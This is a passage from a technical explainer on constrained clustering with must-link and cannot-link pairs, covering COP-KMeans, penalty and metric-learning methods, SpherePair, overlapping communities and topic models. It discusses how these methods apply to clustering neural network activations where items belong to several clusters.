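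Davidson and Ravi, in *The Complexity of Non-Hierarchical Clustering With Instance and Cluster Level Constraints*, measured how often this happens. They ran COP-KMeans on four standard datasets, with 500 random sets of constraints for each number of constraints. The constraints came from the true labels and the number of clusters matched the number of classes, so a valid answer always existed. The algorithm usually succeeded with few constraints, failed much more often with an intermediate number, and succeeded again with many. By then the must-links had merged the constrained items into about one group per class, which left few opportunities for a wrong assignment. With cannot-links alone, failures became steadily more common as the number of constraints grew.

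### Cannot-links and graph colouring

A better search would solve the example with three pictures, but no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Davidson and Ravi show this by translating the problem into graph colouring. Each must-linked group or single item becomes a dot, each cannot-link becomes a line between two dots, and each cluster becomes a colour. Assigning the items to at most k clusters while satisfying every cannot-link is then the same as colouring the dots with at most k colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

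Conversely, we can turn any graph into a list of cannot-links, so a fast method for satisfying cannot-links would also colour graphs quickly. Graph colouring with three or more colours is *NP-complete*, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponentially long in the worst case. This argument doesn't depend on the items' positions, so better activation vectors wouldn't help. Asking fewer questions wouldn't necessarily help either, since the problem stays hard when the number of cannot-links is only proportional to the number of items, as Davidson and Ravi note in *Clustering With Constraints*.

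Several cases are easy, though. With only must-links, the problem takes time proportional to the number of items and constraints. With two clusters, we can put one item in the first, everything it excludes in the second, and continue until we finish or reach a contradiction. Three pictures that all exclude one another would give a contradiction. The problem is also easy if k is larger than the number of cannot-links at every dot, because each dot's cannot-links then rule out at most k − 1 clusters. In the example with six pictures, the dot for {d, e} has two lines and the others have one each, so three clusters are enough in whatever order the algorithm places the groups. A search for hundreds of clusters with a few dozen cannot-links per group would be easy for the same reason.

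### Penalties for broken constraints

An annotator who compares thousands of pictures will make some mistakes, and COP-KMeans has to obey all of them. PCKMeans, from Basu, Banerjee and Mooney (2004), in *Active Semi-Supervision for Pairwise Constrained Clustering*, instead adds a penalty for each broken constraint. Bilenko, Basu and Mooney (2004), in *Integrating Constraints and Metric Learning in Semi-Supervised Clustering*, write the quantity to minimise as:

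J = Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(lᵢ)‖² + Σ over must-links of wᵢⱼ [lᵢ ≠ lⱼ] + Σ over cannot-links of vᵢⱼ [lᵢ = lⱼ]

Here lᵢ is the cluster of item i, μ(lᵢ) is the centre of that cluster, and wᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the penalties. A square bracket equals one if the condition inside it is true and zero otherwise. The first sum is the ordinary k-means error.

In the example with pictures at 0, 4 and 10, suppose each cannot-link has penalty v. There are three ways to form two clusters:

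| Clusters | Squared error | Broken cannot-links | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} and {z} | 8 | 1 | 8 + v |
| {y, z} and {x} | 18 | 1 | 18 + v |
| {x, z} and {y} | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If v is below 42, the best solution violates the statement about x and y, and if v is above 42, it satisfies both statements. This threshold depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying all the positions by ten would raise it to 4,200, so a penalty that works for one layer's activations may be too small to change the clustering in another. Bilenko and colleagues gave every constraint a penalty of one in their experiments.

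The algorithm uses the must-linked groups to choose starting centres, which helps even with few constraints. It then repeats two steps. First it takes the items in random order and assigns each to the cluster that adds least to J, then it moves each centre to the average of its cluster's items. Neither step can raise J, so the procedure settles at a local minimum, which may not be the best solution.

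The objective also follows from a probabilistic model called a *hidden Markov random field*, in which each item's unknown cluster depends on the clusters of the items linked to it. If items scatter around their centres with equal Gaussian noise, and the prior probability of an assignment falls exponentially with its total penalty, then the most probable assignment is the one that minimises J, with the penalties scaled to the noise. Setting a large penalty means placing strong trust in the annotator.

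### Learning a distance from the pairs

Penalties act directly on the items in must-link and cannot-link pairs, and affect other items only by moving the cluster centres. A third approach uses the pairs to learn a new distance, which applies to every item. It replaces the ordinary squared distance with (x − y)ᵀA(x − y), where A is a matrix of weights. A diagonal A gives each neuron its own weight. A full matrix can also stretch or shrink directions that combine several neurons.

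In 2002 Eric Xing and colleagues chose A to minimize the total squared distance between must-linked pairs while keeping the total distance between cannot-linked pairs at one or more. Without the second condition, setting every distance to zero would be the best choice. Kuncheva, Williams and Hennessey (2022), in *A Bibliographic View on Constrained Clustering*, counted 3,669 citations of the 2002 paper, more than for any other work in their collection.

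For the cat and car pictures, the activation vectors are (2, 1, 0, 1) for the plain tabby, (2, 1, 0, 0) for the plain Siamese and (0, 1, 2, 0) for the plain car. With equal weights, the squared distance is 1 between the two cats and 9 between the tabby and the car. Suppose a person must-links the cats and cannot-links the tabby and the car. Setting the weight of neuron 4 to zero reduces the squared distance between the cats to 0 and leaves the car at a squared distance of 8 from both. Every other tabby and Siamese will also be closer together, but the new distance ignores the only neuron that distinguishes the breeds.

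MPCK-Means, from Bilenko and colleagues, combines learned distances with penalties and can learn a separate matrix for each cluster, so clusters can have different shapes. It replaces the k-means error in J with the sum over items of ‖xᵢ − μ(lᵢ)‖² − log det A, where A is the matrix for the item's cluster and defines the distance. The logarithm prevents the weights from shrinking to zero. The penalty for breaking a must-link is larger when the two items are far apart, since the current distance is then badly wrong, and the penalty for breaking a cannot-link is larger when they are close together.

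On six small datasets with up to 1,000 constraints, combining penalties with a learned distance worked better than using either alone. But accuracy with a learned distance sometimes fell at first and recovered only with more constraints, probably because a few pairs gave unreliable estimates of the weights. This is a concern for neural activations because they require many more weights. The six datasets had 4 to 34 measurements per item, while a layer with 768 neurons needs 768 weights for a diagonal matrix and 295,296 for a full one. Bilenko and colleagues named high-dimensional data as the main subject for future work.

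### Soft assignments

Neural methods can learn a more flexible transformation of the data. In Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2021), *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering*, a network converts each item into a new vector and compares it with k centres. The result is a *soft assignment* q, a list of k numbers between zero and one that add up to one. For a pair of items a and b, the losses are:

- Must-link: −log(qₐ · q_b)
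- Cannot-link: −log(1 − qₐ · q_b)

The dot product qₐ · q_b is the probability that the two items land in the same cluster if we draw each item's cluster independently. For example, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have a dot product of 0.59. The loss for this pair is 0.53 for a must-link and 0.89 for a cannot-link.

The must-link loss reaches zero only if both items place all their weight on the same cluster. Two items with the same assignment (0.5, 0.5, 0) still have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore pushes each item towards a single cluster, as well as pushing the two items to agree.

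Putting everything in one cluster would satisfy all the must-links, so Zhang and colleagues also train the network to reconstruct its input. With 3,600 constraints, their method reached an average accuracy of 96.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 81.6% for COP-KMeans and 84.6% for MPCK-Means. On Reuters news stories it reached 95.0%, compared with 71.2% and 76.3%. The older methods used features from the same kind of pretrained network, so the gain didn't come simply from replacing raw pixels or word counts with learned features. However, Zhang and colleagues had removed all news stories with more than one label, the ones most like a picture of a cat on a car.

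### SpherePair

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Angular Constraint Embedding via SpherePair Loss for Constrained Clustering*, leave the cluster assignments out of the loss. Their method, SpherePair, trains a network to place items so that the angle θ between two vectors reflects the constraint:

- Must-link: −log((1 + cos θ)/2), which is zero only if the vectors point the same way.
- Cannot-link: −log(sin² θ) for angles below 90 degrees, and zero for larger angles.

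The target angle for a cannot-link is 90 degrees because three clusters that all exclude one another cannot all be 180 degrees apart. K equally spaced directions can be at most arccos(−1/(K − 1)) apart. For three clusters this is 120 degrees, which gives the same triangle that Elhage and colleagues found for three features in two dimensions. For ten it is about 96 degrees, and it approaches 90 as K grows. Right angles are therefore always possible if the new space has at least K dimensions. SpherePair's number of dimensions can be set freely, whereas a network has to fit its features into a layer of fixed size.

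After training, ordinary k-means clusters the vectors. Zhang and Chen compared SpherePair with six other neural methods on six image datasets and two text datasets, using 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 constraints drawn from the true labels. They used three measures of quality, giving 72 comparisons, and SpherePair came first in more than 60. The table shows SpherePair's test accuracy, in per cent, beside that of the best other method in each case.

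| Dataset | SpherePair, 1,000 | Best rival, 1,000 | SpherePair, 10,000 | Best rival, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-20 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 62.6 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 69.8 | 63.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-10 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| MNIST | 91.7 | 88.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| STL-10 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| Reuters | 91.4 | 87.1 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
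| RCV1-10 | 65.8 | 49.9 | 91.5 | 87.5 |

On several datasets, the difference almost disappears with 10,000 constraints. The larger gains are on harder problems such as CIFAR-100-20, which has 20 broad classes of images, and RCV1-10, whose ten news topics differ greatly in size. Giving 10,000 answers would also take a person about 14 hours at five seconds each.

Two further tests are relevant to activations, where some features are far more common than others and nobody knows how many there are. Zhang and Chen first tested imbalance by starting with 10,000 balanced constraints and adding more from only a few clusters, up to 100,000 in total. Most other methods got worse even though they kept all the original constraints, while SpherePair stayed stable. Zhang and Chen then estimated the number of clusters from the vectors. K equally spaced directions span K − 1 dimensions, so the smallest angle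 between clusters stops changing once a projection keeps that many dimensions. The estimates for CIFAR-100-20 were between 18 and 22, but on RCV1-10 the method found only the six dominant topics out of ten.

### Correct constraints that make clusters worse

The rivals' losses in the test with unbalanced constraints are a case of an older problem. Davidson, Wagstaff and Basu (2006), in *Measuring Constraint-Set Utility for Partitional Clustering Algorithms*, generated 1,000 random sets of 25 constraints for each of four datasets. All the constraints were correct. They ran four algorithms with and without each set, from the same starting centres, and counted how often the constraints lowered accuracy:

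| Algorithm | Glass | Ionosphere | Iris | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP-KMeans | 28% | 26% | 29% | 38% |
| PCKMeans | 1% | 77% | 19% | 34% |
| Learned distance only | 11% | 0% | 36% | 87% |
| MPCK-Means | 0% | 77% | 36% | 74% |

These figures include every drop, however small. On Ionosphere, 77% of the sets lowered the accuracy of PCKMeans, yet its average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 58.9%, so most of the drops must have been tiny. On Wine, even the average accuracy of the learned distance fell, from 93.3% to 91.3%. Someone who interprets a network has only one set of constraints, and that set may lower accuracy even when the average over 1,000 sets is good.

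Even correct constraints can make clustering worse. Suppose that pictures of cats vary widely along a direction that also separates buses from trucks. If all clusters share one learned distance, correct must-links between cats will shrink that direction, and the buses and trucks will merge. Learning a separate distance for each cluster, as MPCK-Means does, can avoid this problem.

Davidson and colleagues proposed two measures to identify useful sets of constraints. *Informativeness* is the share of constraints that the algorithm breaks when it runs without them. In the example with pictures at 0, 4 and 10, k-means puts x and y together and leaves z alone, which breaks one of the two cannot-links, so the informativeness is 0.5. *Coherence* is the share of pairs, each with one must-link and one cannot-link, that do not conflict. Each constraint forms a line segment between its two items. A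 must-link means that the distance along its segment should be shorter, and a cannot-link means that it should be longer. The two conflict if either segment, projected onto the line of the other, overlaps it.

Among fully coherent sets of three constraints, the more informative ones usually gave better results. For example, with a learned distance on the Glass dataset, accuracy was 58.1% for the more informative sets and 49.6% for the less informative ones. Discarding the less coherent half of the 25-constraint sets raised average accuracy by at most two points. The largest gain was on the Wine dataset, where accuracy with a learned distance only returned to the 93.3% it had reached without constraints.

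Coherence would also need a new definition for activations. If two segments join random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the projection of one onto the other is very short but nearly always falls near the other's midpoint. Almost every pair of segments would then count as a conflict, even though they overlap only slightly.

More constraints don't remove the problem. With 3,600 correct constraints, Zhang and colleagues found that 45% of sets lowered the accuracy of COP-KMeans on MNIST and 73% did on Reuters. For MPCK-Means, the figures were 11% and 80%. With their own neural method, no sets lowered accuracy on either dataset, and 6% did on FashionMNIST. They attribute this to their network's ability to move the items until the constraints no longer conflict. This is an advantage if the aim is to sort news stories, but it is a reason for caution if the aim is to learn how a network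 arranges its activations, because the method changes that arrangement.

Methods are also hard to compare because many datasets are used only once. Kuncheva and colleagues found 245 datasets in 76 publications with experiments, and 179 of them appeared only once. They describe the usual test, agreement with labels assigned in advance, as fundamentally flawed.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

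Most of these experiments draw pairs at random, which wastes many of the answers. With 20 clusters of equal size, about 95% of random pairs are cannot-links, and each rules out only one cluster for an item. *Active selection* chooses the next pair based on earlier answers. Basu and colleagues found that it significantly improved accuracy when there were few constraints.

In the example with six pictures, a question about a and c would be wasted after the five statements because the answer already follows from them. A question about a and f would settle all three open pairs, whatever the answer. Once the algorithm has a group for each of k clusters, it can compare a new item with one member of each group, starting with the nearest. If the nearest group is the right one, a single answer places the item, and k − 1 answers are always enough. With 20 clusters, a comparison with a randomly chosen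 item would place the new item only one time in 20.

### An item with two clusters

COP-KMeans, PCKMeans and MPCK-Means give each item a single label, so they can't label the picture of a cat on a car as both cat and car. Chaining constraints reduces the number of questions, but it fails once the picture has correct must-links to both a plain cat and a plain car, because it then wrongly links the plain cat to the plain car.

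Soft assignments can give the mixed picture weight in both clusters, but the weights have to add up to one, so it can't belong fully to both. If the plain cat has the assignment (1, 0) and the plain car has (0, 1), the best compromise for the mixed picture is (0.5, 0.5). Each of its two must-links then has a loss of 0.69, and training can't reduce both.

SpherePair has no such sum. If the cat and car directions are at right angles, the mixed picture's vector can lie at 45 degrees to each, and each must-link then has a loss of only 0.16. The vector shows that the picture is related to both groups, but k-means then assigns it to one of them.

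## What the constraints mean when an item has several clusters

An algorithm can satisfy both correct must-links on the picture of a tabby on a car only if it lets the picture belong to two clusters. But then "these two belong together" can mean more than one thing. A cat on a car and a cat in the snow have only a cat in common, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether they belong together. If the algorithm interprets an answer differently from how the annotator meant it, it will learn something false.

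### Four readings of "together"

The *membership matrix* M has one row per item and one column per cluster, with a one wherever the item belongs to the cluster. If mᵢ is the row of item i, the dot product mᵢ · mⱼ counts the clusters that items i and j share. The table of all these counts is the *co-membership matrix*, MMᵀ. "Together" can then mean at least four things:

| Reading | Must-link | Cannot-link |
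|---|---|---|
| Share one: at least one cluster in common | mᵢ · mⱼ ≥ 1 | mᵢ · mⱼ = 0 |
| Share all: exactly the same clusters | mᵢ = mⱼ | mᵢ ≠ mⱼ |
| Named cluster: both belong to cluster k | Mᵢₖ = Mⱼₖ = 1 | Mᵢₖ = 0 or Mⱼₖ = 0 |
| Stated degree: enough clusters in common | J(i, j) ≥ t | J(i, j) < t |

J is the *Jaccard coefficient*, the number of clusters the two items share divided by the number that at least one of them has. In terms of the rows, it is mᵢ · mⱼ / (mᵢ · mᵢ + mⱼ · mⱼ − mᵢ · mⱼ). It equals 1 for identical sets of clusters and 0 for sets that share none. The threshold t is a value that someone has to choose.

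Suppose the clusters are cat, car and snow. A plain cat has the row (1, 0, 0), a cat on a car has (1, 1, 0), a cat on a car in the snow has (1, 1, 1) and a car in the snow has (0, 1, 1). With "car" as the named cluster and a threshold of one half, the correct answers are:

| Pair | Share one | Share all | Both have a car | At least half in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cat, cat on a car | yes | no | no | yes (1/2) |
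| Plain cat, cat on a car in the snow | yes | no | no | no (1/3) |
| Cat on a car, cat on a car in the snow | yes | no | yes | yes (2/3) |
| Cat on a car, another cat on a car | yes | yes | yes | yes (1) |
| Plain cat, car in the snow | no | no | no | no (0) |

No two columns agree. Classical constrained clustering didn't require a choice between these readings, because its items are all *pure*, meaning each belongs to exactly one cluster. For two pure items, the dot product and the Jaccard coefficient are both 1 if the clusters match and 0 if they don't, so sharing one cluster, sharing all of them and sharing half of them are equivalent. Only the named-cluster reading still differs, since two pure cat items share the cat cluster but not the car cluster.

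Each reading has some precedent. Huleihel and colleagues use the share-one reading in their questions about pairs. *Multi-label ensemble based on variable pairwise constraint projection* (2014) uses a stated degree, giving two samples a must-link if the percentage of labels they have in common reaches a threshold and a cannot-link otherwise. The reason given is that a fixed and very strict rule would leave the two kinds of constraint badly unbalanced. *Exhaustive and Efficient Constraint Propagation* (2011) comes closest to naming a cluster. It forms constraints on photographs from the main objects, such as a horse or a zebra, and ignores backgrounds such as grass and trees. This tells the annotator which kind of similarity counts, though it doesn't name one cluster.

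From here on, unless stated otherwise, a must-link means that two items share at least one cluster, and a cannot-link means that they share none. People can judge whether two items have anything in common without a list of concepts or a threshold. They do need some limit on what counts, because otherwise any two photographs would have something in common just by being photographs.

### Must-links no longer chain

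When each item has one cluster, must-links between a and b and between b and c imply a must-link between a and c. This also holds under the share-all reading, because two rows that both equal a third equal each other. It holds under the named-cluster reading too, because if a and b both have a car, and b and c both have a car, then a and c do too.

Sharing at least one cluster is not transitive, as the earlier example of the plain cat, the cat on a car and the plain car shows. The other classical inference also fails. In a partition, a must-link on (a, b) and a cannot-link on (b, c) imply a cannot-link on (a, c). But if a is the cat on a car, b the plain cat and c the plain car, the first two constraints hold and the third does not, because a and c share the car cluster.

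If a must-link constraint sets a minimum Jaccard similarity, J, between two items' sets of clusters, linking a to b and b to c guarantees only a weaker similarity between a and c. The Jaccard distance, 1 − J, obeys the triangle inequality, so if J is at least 0.8 for both linked pairs, it must be at least 0.6 for a and c. If the minimum is 0.5, a and c may have no clusters in common.

Must-links still chain through a pure item, one that belongs to only one cluster, because everything that shares a cluster with it must be in that cluster. The picture of a plain cat can therefore connect all the pictures must-linked to it, but the picture of a cat on a car can't. To use this, somebody has to know which pictures are pure.

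In the example with six pictures and five statements, the classical reading determined 12 of the 15 pairs. With overlap and no limit on the number of clusters, the same statements determine only the five pairs they mention. No answer can imply or contradict another, because every possible list of yes and no answers for the 15 pairs fits some clustering. One such clustering gives each "yes" pair a cluster containing just those two pictures, and gives each picture with no "yes" a cluster of its own. Two pictures then share a cluster exactly when the answer is yes.

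We can't learn what a network represents from private clusters. They give no information about pictures that nobody has compared, and there can be nearly as many of them as there are answers. To infer anything about other pairs from the answers, we also have to restrict the solution, for example by limiting the number of clusters or requiring each one to fit the activations.

A limit on the number of clusters also brings back the computational difficulty. Suppose each item must have at least one of k clusters, and an overlapping solution satisfies every cannot-link. Two items with a cannot-link have no clusters in common, so they still have different clusters if we keep just one for each item. The result is a graph colouring of the kind Davidson and Ravi studied, so allowing overlap does not make the cannot-links easier to satisfy.

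### Three inputs that no partition can fit

The triangle of features in two dimensions gives the smallest example of the conflict. Take three of its inputs: a = f1 at (1, 0), b = f1 + f2 at (0.5, 0.87) and c = f2 at (−0.5, 0.87). An annotator who sees what each input contains will make three correct statements:

- Must-link: a and b, b and c.
- Cannot-link: a and c.

There are only five ways to partition three items, and each breaks at least one statement:

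| Partition | Broken statements | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c} | must-link b, c | 0.50 |
| {b, c} and {a} | must-link a, b | 0.50 |
| {a, b, c} | cannot-link a, c | 1.67 |
| {a, c} and {b} | all three | 1.50 |
| {a}, {b} and {c} | both must-links | 0 |

COP-KMeans would stop without an answer. PCKMeans would violate a constraint and incur a penalty. With two clusters and equal penalties, it would have to choose between the first two rows, which are tied, so the mixed input would lose either its first feature or its second, depending on where the algorithm started. Better data or a better search wouldn't help, because the statements are all correct and the problem is the requirement that b have one cluster.

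With overlap, the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) satisfy all three statements. Their co-membership matrix is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The off-diagonal numbers match the answers, and each diagonal number counts the clusters an input belongs to. Input b must belong to at least two clusters because it shares one with a and one with c, while a and c share none. These answers would contradict each other in a partition, but here they prove that clusters overlap, provided the answers are right.

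The statements don't determine the whole matrix. The row (1, 1, 1) for b would also satisfy them, and ruling it out would take another cannot-link between b and an input containing only f3. Must-links between every pair of three inputs determine even less, because they can come from one cluster or from three. For example, each pair of the inputs f1 + f2, f2 + f3 and f1 + f3 shares a feature, but no feature is common to all three.

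Scripps and Tan (2010), in *Constrained overlapping clusters*, call items like b *bridge-nodes* and distinguish three quantities to minimise. *Incompleteness* is when similar objects end up in different clusters, *impurity* is when one cluster contains dissimilar objects, and *overlap* is when objects appear in more than one cluster. The partition {a, b} and {c} is incomplete, the single cluster {a, b, c} is impure, and the overlapping solution avoids both problems by putting b in two clusters. Scripps and Tan show that minimising all three quantities together is intractable, so they use approximate algorithms. Overlap is penalised even though we want to find it, because otherwise a private cluster for each similar pair would always remove incompleteness and impurity.

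### Overlapping communities

Most of the experiments on overlapping clusters with pairwise constraints come from Elham Alghamdi and Derek Greene, who study communities in networks of people or products. In the first, *Semi-Supervised Overlapping Community Finding with Pairwise Constraints* (2017), they pointed out that must-links aren't transitive when a member can belong to several communities. If A must link with B, and B with C, A and C don't have to share a community. They warned that an algorithm that ignores this may perform worse as it receives more constraints.

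One remedy is to query more pairs. If item *a* has must-links to both *b* and *c*, but no one has compared *b* with *c*, the three form an *open triad*. The procedure starts with a small random set of constraints, finds every open triad among the must-links and queries the uncompared pair in each. It adds each answer to the must-links or cannot-links, then repeats with new random pairs until it has used up its query budget.

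This requires asking about pairs whose answers could be inferred in a partition. A member with ten must-links has 45 pairs of partners, and each pair may need its own question. But these are the questions that can reveal overlap, because a "no" means that the member linked to both partners belongs to at least two communities.

The 2017 algorithm, PC-GCE, builds on *greedy clique expansion*:

1. Find groups of members who all have links to one another, and use them as seeds.
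2. Expand the largest unused seed by repeatedly adding the neighbour that most improves the community's fitness, a measure of how many of its members' links stay inside it. Skip any neighbour that has a cannot-link to someone already in the community.
3. If two members of the result still have a cannot-link, remove the one that fits less well.
4. Discard the result if it nearly duplicates an earlier community, and return to step 2.

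An item can join several communities because each community grows separately. The algorithm uses must-link answers only to find open triads. When Alghamdi and Greene also considered must-links while expanding communities, they got a few very large ones. We would expect this if each new member brought in its must-link partners, and they brought in theirs. They also argue that the fitness measure already satisfies many must-links, so cannot-links provide most of the new information.

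That second argument may not transfer to activations. In a social network, two members of the same community usually have links or common friends, so the network's structure already tends to group them. In the triangle example, the inputs f1 + f2 and f1 + f3 share a feature but are 1.73 apart, the same distance as f1 and f2, which share none. Distance alone would not satisfy the must-link between the two sums, so dropping that constraint would lose information.

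Alghamdi and Greene tested PC-GCE on synthetic networks of 1,000 members with known communities. They varied the number of communities per overlapping member from two to five, and the number of overlapping members from 250 to all 1,000. Correct constraints covered 1 to 5% of all pairs. They averaged the results over 20 runs and measured agreement with the true communities by a form of *normalised mutual information* designed for overlap, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These are the scores for small communities, of 10 to 50 members, when every member overlaps:

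| Communities per member | No constraints | 1% of pairs | 5% of pairs | Best other method, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The most striking result, the rise from 0 to between 0.62 and 0.67, overstates the benefit of the constraints, because greedy clique expansion failed completely on that network while another method, MOSES, reached 0.52 without any human answers. The gain over the best alternative is therefore 0.10 to 0.15. With five communities per member, MOSES did better without constraints than PC-GCE did with the maximum number. Larger communities were harder still, and with three communities per member the score rose only from 0.26 to 0.35.

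A network of 1,000 members has 499,500 pairs, so even 1% is about 5,000 constraints, or seven hours of work at five seconds each. Five times as many constraints added only 0.05 to the score when each member belonged to three communities. In one case, with 250 members belonging to four communities each, constraining 1% of pairs lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.62 even though all the constraints were correct, and it took correct constraints on 3% of pairs to do better than no constraints.

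The 2018 method, PC-SLPA, uses both kinds of constraint. Each member keeps a memory of community labels, starting with one unique label, and repeatedly adds the label that is most popular among those its neighbours send. The constraints change this in several places:

- Members with a must-link exchange labels at the start, and each then counts as the other's neighbour even if the network has no link between them.
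- Members with a cannot-link never send labels to each other.
- After the exchanges, if the two members of a must-link have different leading labels, each receives the other's, unless that would put it with someone it has a cannot-link to.
- If the two members of a cannot-link hold the same label, the one that has received it less often loses it.

At the end, each member keeps all the labels that are frequent enough in its memory. In the example with three inputs, b can pick up one label from a and another from c, while the cannot-link rules prevent a and c from keeping the same label.

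Constraints helped PC-SLPA less consistently on real networks than on synthetic ones. Alghamdi and Greene tested it on products bought together on Amazon, co-authors in the DBLP database of computer science papers, and friends on YouTube. With constraints on 5% of pairs, the score rose from 0.957 to 0.972 on Amazon and from 0.897 to 0.933 on DBLP. On YouTube, it fell from 0.630 to 0.601 with constraints on 1% of pairs, and didn't exceed the unconstrained score until 4% of pairs were constrained. The YouTube network has 6,426 members, so 4% of pairs is about 826,000 constraints, too many to collect by hand. Alghamdi and Greene acknowledge that generating large numbers of constraints may be impractical.

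*Active semi-supervised overlapping community finding with pairwise constraints* (Alghamdi and Greene, 2019) therefore adds a strategy for choosing informative pairs, to keep the number of human answers low. How much each answer tells us is a separate problem from what it means, and it determines whether the approach is practical.

### Mistakes that no longer contradict anything

When must-links don't chain, a wrong answer does less damage because it doesn't spread to other pairs, but it is also harder to notice. In a partition, two must-links and a cannot-link among three items mean at least one answer is wrong, and some methods for non-overlapping communities use this pattern to find unreliable constraints. Alghamdi, Rushe and colleagues (2020), in *Overlapping community finding with noisy pairwise constraints*, point out that the same pattern is "legitimate" when communities overlap. A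 program that treated the three statements about a, b and c as a contradiction would delete a correct one, and with it the evidence that b is a mixture.

They use the network, rather than the answers themselves, to look for mistakes. For each constraint, they describe how the network connects the two members, including whether the two are directly linked, how many neighbours they share and the length of the shortest path between them. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild these descriptions, should rebuild unusual ones less accurately, so a large error suggests a wrong answer. To test this, they deliberately reverse some of the answers and measure how often a wrong constraint has a larger error than a correct one, where guessing would give 0.5.

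On networks of 1,000 members, the average score over six autoencoder designs was 0.79 for cannot-links and 0.64 for must-links. On networks of 5,000, it was 0.83 for cannot-links but only 0.44 for must-links, which is worse than guessing. Detection also became harder as overlap increased. In the smaller networks, the score for cannot-links fell from 0.83 when 10% of members overlapped to 0.74 when half did.

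The result for must-links suggests a problem for activations. Two pictures that share only one of several features can have very different activation vectors, so a correct must-link between them may look as odd as a mistaken one. Asking several people about the same pair would be more reliable, but it multiplies the number of judgments needed.

### Words with several senses

The same problem arises in topic models, where the items are words and the clusters are topics. A topic model such as *latent Dirichlet allocation* treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The word "light" can have a high probability in both a topic about lamps and a topic about luggage, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated concepts. A word's probabilities across the topics correspond to its row in M, except that they can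 take any value between zero and one instead of only zero or one.

Andrzejewski, Zhu and Craven (2009), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Topic Modeling via Dirichlet Forest Priors*, let a user state preferences about pairs of words. Their definitions are:

- Must-link: the two words have similar probabilities in every topic. Both can be high or both low.
- Cannot-link: no topic gives both words a high probability.

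A biologist might add a must-link between "termination" and "disassembly", which describe the same phase of a biological process. If one topic mixes wishes about getting into college with wishes about curing cancer, someone studying people's wishes might add a cannot-link between "college" and "cure" to separate them.

Here a must-link requires two words to share all their topics (the share-all reading), and a cannot-link forbids them from sharing even one (the share-one reading). Many pairs fit neither. "Light" and "bright" both have a high probability in the topic about lamps, which rules out a cannot-link, but only "light" has a high probability in the topic about luggage, which rules out a must-link. A user who has to choose between the two constraints will label this pair wrongly.

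Andrzejewski and colleagues encode these preferences in the prior, the distribution from which the model draws each topic's word probabilities. They replace the usual prior, a *Dirichlet distribution*, because it can't express a must-link properly. For example, with three words A, B and C, the settings (50, 50, 1) make A and B similar only by giving each a probability near one half in every topic.

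The new prior draws the probabilities in two stages. It first divides the total between C and the pair {A, B}, in proportions that can vary widely from topic to topic. It then divides the pair's share almost equally between A and B. In one draw, the pair receives 0.91 and C receives 0.09. The pair's share then splits 58 to 42, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.53, 0.38 and 0.09. A strength setting controls how even the second split is, and at its lowest value the must-link has no effect.

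For cannot-links, the method finds the largest sets of words that can occur together without breaking a constraint, and each topic favours one set. If B has cannot-links to both A and C, the sets are {A, C} and {B}. A topic can then give high probabilities to A and C or to B, but is unlikely to give them to B together with A or C. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of words, and 30 words can have as many as 3^10 = 59,049 sets, but there were never more than three in the experiments.

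Because the must-link is share-all, it is transitive, and the method starts by adding every must-link implied by the stated ones. It then requires the constraints to be "consistent", meaning that no pair may have both a must-link and a cannot-link, whether stated or implied. This rules out the example with three inputs. If "light" has must-links to "bright" and "weight", the method adds a must-link between "bright" and "weight", so a user can't add the cannot-link that would keep them apart. Even without that cannot-link, the model favors similar probabilities for all three words in every topic, which merges the two senses just as k-means merged the plain tabby with the plain car.

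Chen and Liu (2014), in *Mining Topics in Documents*, try to avoid this merger by detecting when two must-links on the same word concern different senses. A program finds their must-links by looking for pairs of words that often appear together in the topics of many earlier document collections, so each must-link has a record of the topics that support it. If two must-links share a word, the method counts the topics that support both and divides by the number that support whichever must-link has more support. A ratio below a threshold suggests that the word has a different sense in each must-link.

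Suppose that "light" appears with "bright" in ten earlier topics, with "luminance" in eight, and with "weight" in nine. If six topics support both of the first two links, their ratio is 6/10 and they probably concern the same sense of "light". If no topic supports both the "bright" and "weight" links, their ratio is zero, and the method keeps them separate.

This addresses the same uncertainty as an open triad. Alghamdi and Greene would ask a person about "bright" and "weight", whereas Chen and Liu infer the answer from other documents. Something similar might work for activations. If the pictures that share something with both a and b are mostly different from those that share something with both b and c, the two must-links probably concern different features. But this would need many answers about the same few pictures, or a trustworthy substitute for those answers.

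### Scoring agreement between label sets

The community methods build overlap into a search procedure, and the topic models build it into a prior. Bonchi, Gionis and Ukkonen (2011), in *Overlapping Correlation Clustering*, define it directly as an optimisation problem. The input is a similarity s between zero and one for every pair of items, and the output is a set of labels for each item. The aim is to minimise the total disagreement:

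Σ |s(i, j) − H(Lᵢ, Lⱼ)|

Here Lᵢ is the label set of item i, which holds the same information as the item's row in M, and H measures the similarity of two label sets. Bonchi and colleagues consider two versions of H. One is 1 if the sets share any label and 0 otherwise, which is the share-one reading. The other is the Jaccard coefficient, which turns the stated-degree reading into a graded score and so needs no threshold. If each item can have only one label, the problem reduces under both versions to ordinary correlation clustering, which looks for the partition that agrees best with the similarities.

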